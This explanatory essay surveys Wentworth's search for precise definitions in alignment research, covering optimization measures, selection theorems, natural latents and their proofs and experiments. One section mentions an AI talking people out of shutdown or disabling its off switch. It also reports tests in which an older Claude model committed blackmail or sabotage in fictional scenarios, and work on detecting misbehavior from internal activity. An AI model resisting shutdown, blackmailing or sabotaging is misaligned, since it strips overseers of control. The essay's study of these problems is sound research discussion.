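All this assumes that concepts such as optimization have definitions as good as Shannon's. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) looked for one. It began with a measure from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early researcher in the field, based on the probability of getting a result at least as good by default. If eight outcomes are equally likely by default, the probability of getting the second best or better is 2/8, so reaching the second best counts as 2 bits of optimization. But the measure uses only the ranking of outcomes, so it stays the same whether the second best is nearly perfect or nearly worthless. An alternative based on Wentworth's work uses utilities, but multiplying every utility by ten also multiplies the supposed number of bits by ten, even though the preferences are the same.

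In a follow-up that August, the same researchers wrote down what they wanted from a measure that compares an action with a default:

- It should change continuously with the probabilities and utilities.
- Multiplying all utilities by a positive number should make no difference.
- Adding a constant to all utilities should make no difference.
- It should be zero if the action leaves expected utility (the average utility, weighted by probability) unchanged.
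- It should be higher whenever expected utility is higher.
- For a random mixture of two actions, it should be the weighted average of their separate values.

They proved that these six demands allow only one kind of measure:

k × (expected utility with the action − expected utility by default)

The last demand makes the measure an average of scores for individual outcomes. The fifth requires those scores to rank every gamble as the utilities do, so by a standard theorem of decision theory, they must equal the utilities multiplied by a positive number k and shifted by a constant. The fourth demand fixes the constant, but nothing fixes k, which can depend on the utilities and the default as long as it cancels any change of units.

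This answer is disappointing because, for a given set of preferences, every such measure ranks actions by expected utility, which people could already do. It is also disappointing because the measures can disagree when comparing across different preferences. Suppose three outcomes are worth 0, 5 and 10 to one person and 0, 0 and 10 to another, and an action raises each person's expected utility by 5. If k is one divided by the range of the utilities, the action scores 0.5 for both people. If k is one divided by their standard deviation, it scores about 1.22 for the first person and 1.06 for the second. Choosing either measure would be ad hoc by the standard of the 2021 essay.

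Scott Garrabrant, another alignment researcher, suggested a measure that meets the first five demands but not the sixth. It is the size of the smallest change to the default probabilities that would do at least as well as the action did, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. If success has a 50% chance by default, raising it to 75% counts as about 0.21 bits. A fifty-fifty mixture of that action and the default succeeds 62.5% of the time and counts as 0.05 bits, whereas the sixth demand would require 0.10. This is more interesting than expected utility, but according to the follow-up, other measures of the change could replace the divergence, so Garrabrant's measure still involves a choice.

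The researchers also considered that their starting point might be wrong. Utility functions may already be the right account of optimization, or the right account may need only a ranking of outcomes. Their result is therefore evidence against one way of finding a True Name, but it doesn't rule out others.

### Can mathematics settle it without experiments?

Alex Altair, who favors the approach based on rankings, defended this way of working in *Agent foundations* (Altair, 2025). He described agent foundations as neither quite mathematics nor quite science, because it studies something in the real world almost entirely with mathematics. The powerful agents that concern him don't exist yet, and he doesn't think current AI systems behave the way he wants to understand. He believes researchers already have enough information about agents and only need to understand it. His example is the theory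 of computation, much of which people worked out before they had computers.

His critics doubted the comparison. One called it a selection effect, since people remember the few elegant theories that turned out to describe the world and forget the many that didn't. The same critic added that computation may be unusually easy to formalize, and that any theory of agency can be tested on humans and existing AI systems. Another compared the field to string theory, which studies energies that no experiment can reach.

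Altair replied that he wants a theory that makes testable predictions about current systems, but had none ready after a little over three years. That is a fair answer to a demand for immediate experiments, though it gives outsiders little reason to share his confidence. Computation also had support that agency still lacks. In the 1930s Alonzo Church, Alan Turing and others formalized it in very different ways, and their definitions turned out to cover the same functions. This is the kind of agreement Wentworth's first test requires.

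### Advice, manipulation and written principles

In 2022 Wentworth suggested that a True Name for corrigibility, an AI's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down, might be enough without one for human values. *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* (Byrnes, 2026) argues that corrigibility probably has no useful True Name. An AI that talks people out of shutting it down is no more corrigible than one that disables the switch, so a definition has to separate manipulation from good advice. Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of AI designed like the human brain, thinks people make this distinction by asking whether a choice came from someone's own free will, which they picture as having no earlier cause. Real choices do have earlier causes, so the better an AI can predict people, the less sense the distinction will make to it.

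Byrnes went through the possible repairs and found problems with each. Penalizing an AI for changing what people want would also penalize it for telling them important facts. An AI that didn't care what people ended up believing would be bad at explaining anything difficult.

Wentworth replied that general intelligence seems to work by breaking problems into subproblems. If the part of a mind working on one subproblem could take over the parts working on others, he argued, the mind would never finish anything complicated, so every general intelligence must contain some form of corrigibility between its parts. He admitted that this doesn't show what the corrigibility consists of. Byrnes answered that human minds don't have such separate parts, and that people keep the larger goal in mind while working on a smaller one. Even if Wentworth is right about minds, his argument may not extend to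 an AI and its users, because they may not share a goal as the parts of one mind do.

Byrnes also mentions the option of training AI systems to judge good and bad behavior as people do, which he describes as giving up on True Names. AI companies already do something close to this. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out in ordinary language the values that Anthropic wants its AI model Claude to have. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested ways of training on such principles, using fictional situations that tempted an older Claude model to commit blackmail or sabotage. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting similar temptations reduced its rate of misbehavior only from 22% to 15%. A much smaller set, in which the assistant gave users thoughtful advice about their own ethical dilemmas, reduced it to about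 1%. This suggests that an AI can apply what it learns from reasons to new situations without anyone defining "good" mathematically, although the researchers say their tests can't rule out harmful behavior elsewhere. In December, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. Lindsey's team at Anthropic is now working on ways to detect misbehavior from a model's internal activity, because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

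## How does the view appear in Wentworth's own research?

Wentworth posted *Selection Theorems* (2021) six months after the essay on ad hoc definitions. In it, he proposed a research program and advised newcomers to read the earlier essay "to help build some useful aesthetic intuitions." This is the clearest link between the essay and his own research. Another is in the comments on the essay, where he worked through an example of what he calls natural abstraction. His 2025 paper on natural abstraction doesn't cite the essay, so readers can only infer an influence from the similar reasoning.

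### Selection theorems

A selection theorem is a result about what kinds of agent a process such as evolution, AI training or market competition will select for in a broad class of environments. Wentworth wants to use such theorems to find an agent's "type signature." In programming, a type signature specifies the kinds of data a function takes in and returns. For an agent, it covers what the parts are (such as goals and a world model), what passes between them, and how they relate to the underlying physical system.

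A commenter on the March essay cited the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem as an existing result in which several intuitions specify one answer. The theorem requires that an agent's preferences among gambles rank every pair, be consistent from one pair to the next, change smoothly with the probabilities, and stay the same if both gambles are mixed with a third. Any agent that meets these conditions chooses as if it were maximizing expected utility, and its choices determine its utilities except for their scale and zero point.

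If the worst outcome has a utility of 0 and the best has a utility of 1, an agent that is indifferent between an apple and a 70% chance of the best outcome (with the worst outcome otherwise) must give the apple a utility of 0.7. With endpoints of 32 and 212, which Fahrenheit uses for freezing and boiling water, the apple would have a utility of 158 and the agent would make the same choices. The choice of endpoints is therefore harmless, which is what the essay asks of any freedom left in a good definition.

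But uniqueness doesn't help if the demands are wrong for the system. Wentworth thinks this is the problem with existing coherence theorems, which imply that an agent must maximize expected utility or else waste resources. On AXRP he said that financial markets led him to this view. Traders find it very hard to extract free money from a market, so the theorems seem to imply that the market as a whole has a utility function. But economists have shown that it generally doesn't, because the trades it will accept depend on how wealth is divided among the traders, and earlier trades affect that division.

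For example, suppose some traders keep 80% of their wealth in Apple shares and 20% in Google, and others do the reverse. Together they hold 150 shares of each company. If the two groups are equally rich, one Apple share trades for one Google share. If past trades have left the Apple enthusiasts with seven-ninths of the wealth, one Apple share trades for two Google shares. The market's total holdings are the same in both cases, but its preferences differ. The coherence theorems rule this out by assuming that preferences don't depend on how a system reached its current state. Wentworth fixed this by describing such a system as a committee with several utility functions, which never passes up a change that would benefit one member without harming another.

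### Repairing the definition of a model

Wentworth's Gooder Regulator Theorem fixes a definition of "model" that was too weak. In 1970 Roger Conant and Ross Ashby, who studied control systems, proved a theorem that people usually summarize as "every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system." But they used "model" to mean little more than that the regulator's action is a function of the system's state. Under that definition, a heater that is always off would count as a model in a place where off is always the best setting.

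In Wentworth's version, the regulator has to store what it has learned before it finds out what task it will face. For example, a doctor might see a patient's test results and write a note for a colleague without knowing which treatments will be available. If one treatment is worth giving only when the chance of disease is above 65%, the note has to distinguish a patient with a 60% chance from one with a 70% chance. Other treatments will have other thresholds, so the note has to preserve the exact probability. But two sets of test results that lead to the same probability can share a note. The shortest note that always allows the best decision therefore contains only the probability of disease given the tests.

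The theorem generalizes this. If the possible tasks are varied enough, the smallest memory that allows the best performance is equivalent to a probability distribution over the system's states, updated on what the regulator has observed. The probabilities follow from the task, so they don't have to be stipulated as a requirement for a model.

The essay starts with what people intuitively expect of a concept, while selection theorems start with an environment and derive what structure does well there. Charlie Steiner, a commenter on *Selection Theorems*, preferred to start with what people want from a model of an agent, such as being able to compare two models' ratings of the same future. Wentworth replied that the agent might not fit the model they want. Similarly, if a forecast puts half its probability near 0 and half near 100, anyone who insists on a single best estimate will get 50, which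 is misleading.

Wentworth still relies on intuition to decide whether a theorem is about the right thing. On AXRP, he called the usual measures of modularity in neural networks "hacky," because researchers compute them from the graph of connections when they want to know how information flows between parts. He expected a wrong definition to produce theorems that assume a lot and prove little, because it would exclude some modular systems and include some that aren't modular in the way that matters.

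Reviewers liked the program more than its results. One called it among the most useful directions in the foundations of alignment. Another thought the essay valuable but had seen little research on selection theorems in the couple of years since, and wondered whether the problem was too hard for the field. A third, DragonGod, was enthusiastic but doubted that "agent" was the True Name of the systems that matter, since language models that have only learned to predict text don't fit the usual picture of an agent. DragonGod suggested theorems about whatever an optimization process produces, whether or not it is an agent. The worry seems reasonable, since Wentworth had already found that markets don't fit the standard theory.

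### The height of a wall

Wentworth was already studying abstraction when a commenter on the March essay raised a related problem. Suppose someone has to guess a number from 1 to 10. Learning whether it is odd or even provides 1 bit of information, and so does learning whether it is above 5½. The second fact is much more useful if being nearly right is worth something, but mutual information is the same for both. The commenter had settled on minimizing the average squared error, but could give no principled reason for squaring.

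Wentworth thought mutual information was still the right tool, and that the missing piece was a fact about the world. Suppose the number is the height of a wall in bricks. People care about the rough height because it affects many other things, such as whether a tall person will hit their head, whether a bookshelf will fit and whether the building shades the neighbor's yard. Whether the number of bricks is odd or even affects almost nothing far away, because noise in other things quickly wipes out its effect.

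The commenter who had raised the problem of hash functions objected that somebody could take electron microscope images of one brick and bury the hard drives on the Moon. The Moon would then hold a great deal of information about the brick, but none of it would help someone choose a ladder. Wentworth answered that the number of different places where information is relevant matters, not the amount of information. A person can learn about the wall's height from its shadow, from across the city, or by standing a couch on end inside the building.

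He had also tested the idea on a simple model, a network of normally distributed variables in which each one directly affects only a few others. He picked one neighborhood of the network, X, and used covariances to calculate what could be learned about it from many other neighborhoods. Covariance is enough here because jointly normal variables with zero covariance are independent. Usually a few weighted sums of the variables in X captured nearly everything that could be learned about X from another neighborhood, and the sums were about the same for each of the other neighborhoods. An observer almost anywhere in the network would therefore learn the same few things about X.

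This idea is part of the natural abstraction hypothesis, which holds that many kinds of mind will arrive at similar summaries of the world, and that people mostly use these summaries too. As evidence, Wentworth noted that babies need only one or two examples to learn a word. There are 2^(2^1,000,000) ways to sort all possible million-bit images into apples and non-apples, so a learner with no prior idea of what a concept looks like would need about 2^1,000,000 examples.

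### Two conditions for a natural latent

A latent variable is something that a model uses to explain observations but that nobody observes directly. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, asked when two agents who make the same predictions can be sure of translating one's latent variables into the other's. They call a latent variable Λ natural if it meets two conditions for two observed parts of the world, X₁ and X₂:

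- **Mediation.** X₁ and X₂ are independent given Λ, so Λ accounts for everything they have in common.
- **Redundancy.** Someone could work out Λ from X₁ alone, and also from X₂ alone.

The temperature of a gas is their standard example. Someone could measure it in any sizable part of a container, and it is the only information that two well-separated parts share, because the chaotic motion of the molecules soon destroys the rest.

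The main theorem is that any mediating variable determines any redundant one. The exact version has a short proof. Let Λ be a mediator and let R be redundant, so that R = f(X₁) = g(X₂) for some functions f and g. Given a value of Λ, let p be the probability that R equals some value r. This happens exactly when f(X₁) and g(X₂) both equal r. Since X₁ and X₂ are independent given Λ, so are f(X₁) and g(X₂), and the probability that both equal r is p × p. Therefore p = p², so p must be 0 or 1, which means that Λ determines R.

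A natural latent is both a mediator and redundant. If two agents each have a natural latent for the same observations, each latent determines the other, so they are the same variable up to relabeling.

Wentworth and Lorell also proved a converse. Suppose Alice wants a latent that she can calculate from whatever mediator Bob uses. Bob could use X₁ itself as his mediator, because X₁ and X₂ are independent once X₁ is known, and he could use X₂ for the same reason. Alice must therefore be able to calculate her latent from X₁ alone and from X₂ alone, which is the redundancy condition. If her latent also mediates, it must be a natural latent.

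### A coin with an unknown bias

Real cases usually meet these conditions only approximately. Suppose someone flips the same coin in two batches of 1,000. Given the coin's bias, the batches are independent, so the bias meets the mediation condition exactly. It almost meets the redundancy condition, because each batch estimates a bias near one half to about ±0.016 (one standard error), though no finite number of flips can reveal the bias exactly. If every bias was equally likely to begin with, the first batch provides about 4.4 bits of information about the bias, and the second adds only about half a bit.

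Wentworth and Lorell's calculation uses a coarse variable, whether the first batch of flips is mostly heads or mostly tails. Someone who sees only the second batch can nearly always tell which it is, with an average remaining uncertainty of 0.058 bits. Most of that uncertainty comes from coins with a bias within about 0.03 of one half. In the approximate version of the theorem, the uncertainty about the redundant variable given the mediator is at most the error in mediation plus twice the error in redundancy. Here the redundant variable is the first batch's majority and the mediator is the coin's bias, so the bound is 0 + 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits. Someone who knows the bias can therefore almost always predict the majority.

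### Is this what "abstraction" means?

Natural latents meet the March essay's standard of uniqueness better than most definitions. The demand for guaranteed translation leads to the two conditions, and at most one variable satisfies both, up to relabeling. Sometimes none does. If two thermometers are noisy enough that any pair of readings is possible, the only thing someone could work out for certain from either reading alone is a constant. A constant doesn't explain why the readings tend to agree, so no exact natural latent exists.

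Uniqueness also doesn't show that the definition captures what people mean by abstraction. Given two copies of a file of random bits, the whole file is a natural latent, since either copy reveals it and nothing else connects them. Yet the file doesn't summarize anything, and it resembles the hard drives on the Moon more than the height of a wall. Wentworth could reply that an abstraction has to be redundant across many parts of the world, but that would add a condition to the definition.

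On AXRP, Wentworth said that a good account of abstraction should recognize both mutual information and a water bottle as natural abstractions, and explain why six numbers are enough to describe the position of a bottle made of a huge number of particles. In *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025), he called natural latents a "major foothold" but listed much that they leave out. They show which information a high-level description needs, but reveal little about how to represent it, what laws connect the high-level variables, or how to generate realistic details from a summary.

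Commenters on the update were less impressed. One thought Wentworth was repeating a mistake Francis Bacon had criticized, jumping from a few examples to a general theory. This commenter also thought he was treating very different things alike, such as a particular tree and the category "tree," and expected concepts like love and humor to depend on how human minds work, so an AI might not share them. Another commenter compared looking for a formula for good concepts to looking for a formula for a strong economy.

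One of Wentworth's open questions is why technical diagrams so often consist of boxes joined by lines. A third commenter answered that people can't follow more than a few interacting causes. Nobody draws a diagram explaining why methanol freezes at −98°C instead of −96°C, because it would need too many arrows. If that is right, some abstractions that look natural are only convenient for people.

### Trouble with approximation

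Earlier versions of the theory couldn't handle approximation. *Natural Latents: The Math* described this as a major gap that the new framework filled, but the framework turned out to fill only part of it.

One weakness is that the agents have to make the same predictions. Wentworth and Lorell showed that natural latents are not robust to tiny mixtures, in which each agent gives a very small probability to the other's view. Suppose Alice is almost sure that a cable copies a million-bit file perfectly, while Bob is almost sure that it outputs random noise. Each gives the other's theory a probability of 1 in 2⁵⁰, so about 50 bits of evidence would be enough to change either one's mind. For Alice, the file is a natural latent to within about a billionth of a bit. An empty summary meets the same standard for Bob, so their latents differ by a million bits.

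The other problem was an error in a proof. The original definition allowed a latent to contain irrelevant random noise. *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* introduced a stricter kind of latent, which someone can work out from each part of the world. Wentworth and Lorell wanted to prove that whenever a noisy natural latent exists, a strict one exists too, with errors of a similar size. In April 2025 they offered a $500 bounty for a proof, and that August they posted their own.

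Their proof relied on *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*, which concerns replacing a latent with a random draw based on only one part of the world. Wentworth and Lorell believed they had shown that this could increase the relevant error at most ninefold. They measured error with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, shrank all the errors until they were tiny, then replaced the divergence with a simpler squared distance.

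In October, Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood found that the replacement wasn't valid. It works when the ratio of two probabilities is close to 1, as with 0.50 and 0.51. But it can fail for 0.001 and 0.002, which differ by very little even though one is twice the other. They also found a case where the error grew more than tenfold. Wentworth and Lorell soon confirmed that it could grow by any factor, and said there was a greater than 80% chance that the flaw was fatal to a big part of their theory.

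One of their responses closely resembles the March essay. They considered whether they had been measuring error in the wrong way, but they wanted "a principled story which fully determines some other error metric" rather than whichever measure happened to work. At the end of October, Lorell proved a similar result using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is the mutual information between a sample and which of two distributions it came from. Its square root behaves like a distance, so Lorell could bound the total error by adding up the steps along a path. The new error is at most five times the sum of the original errors.

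Lorell admitted that this measure looked rather ad hoc beside the old one and said the choice needed a better justification, which is the right concern by the essay's standard. A commenter suggested starting from the purpose. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures the loss from using a false distribution in place of the true one, the commenter argued, so it should treat the two differently, and anyone who wishes it were symmetric probably needs another tool.

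Wentworth and Lorell couldn't repair the August proof, but about a year later they posted a new one. The mistake didn't affect the theorem that a mediator determines a redundant variable, because that theorem's proof doesn't use resampling. *Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms* gives a separate, shorter proof of it.

### Tests on trained models

The theory has had much less success in practice. In late 2023 and early 2024, Wentworth and Lorell spent three or four months trying to build an image editor that would find natural latents inside an image-generating neural network and let people change them. They hoped a user could, for example, move one person's head without changing the rest of the picture. It didn't work very well, and at the end of 2024 Wentworth called the project a pretty major mistake, mainly because they had learned so little from it. An earlier experiment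 on a small network trained on handwritten digits had worked about as well, but he had counted it as a success because he was only trying to make some natural-looking change. Several weeks of applying the theory to fluid flow also produced nothing notable.

Those failures mean that the support for natural latents as a definition comes almost entirely from proofs and simple examples. They don't show that the definition is wrong, because the researchers deliberately tried the quickest and crudest methods first. By the end of 2025, Wentworth and Lorell's main focus had shifted to finding the next way to make progress. One approach is to train different networks on images or video of the physical world and look for representations they share. Wentworth prefers images to text for this, because a pattern of pixels has a simpler relationship to a physical dog than a pattern of words does.
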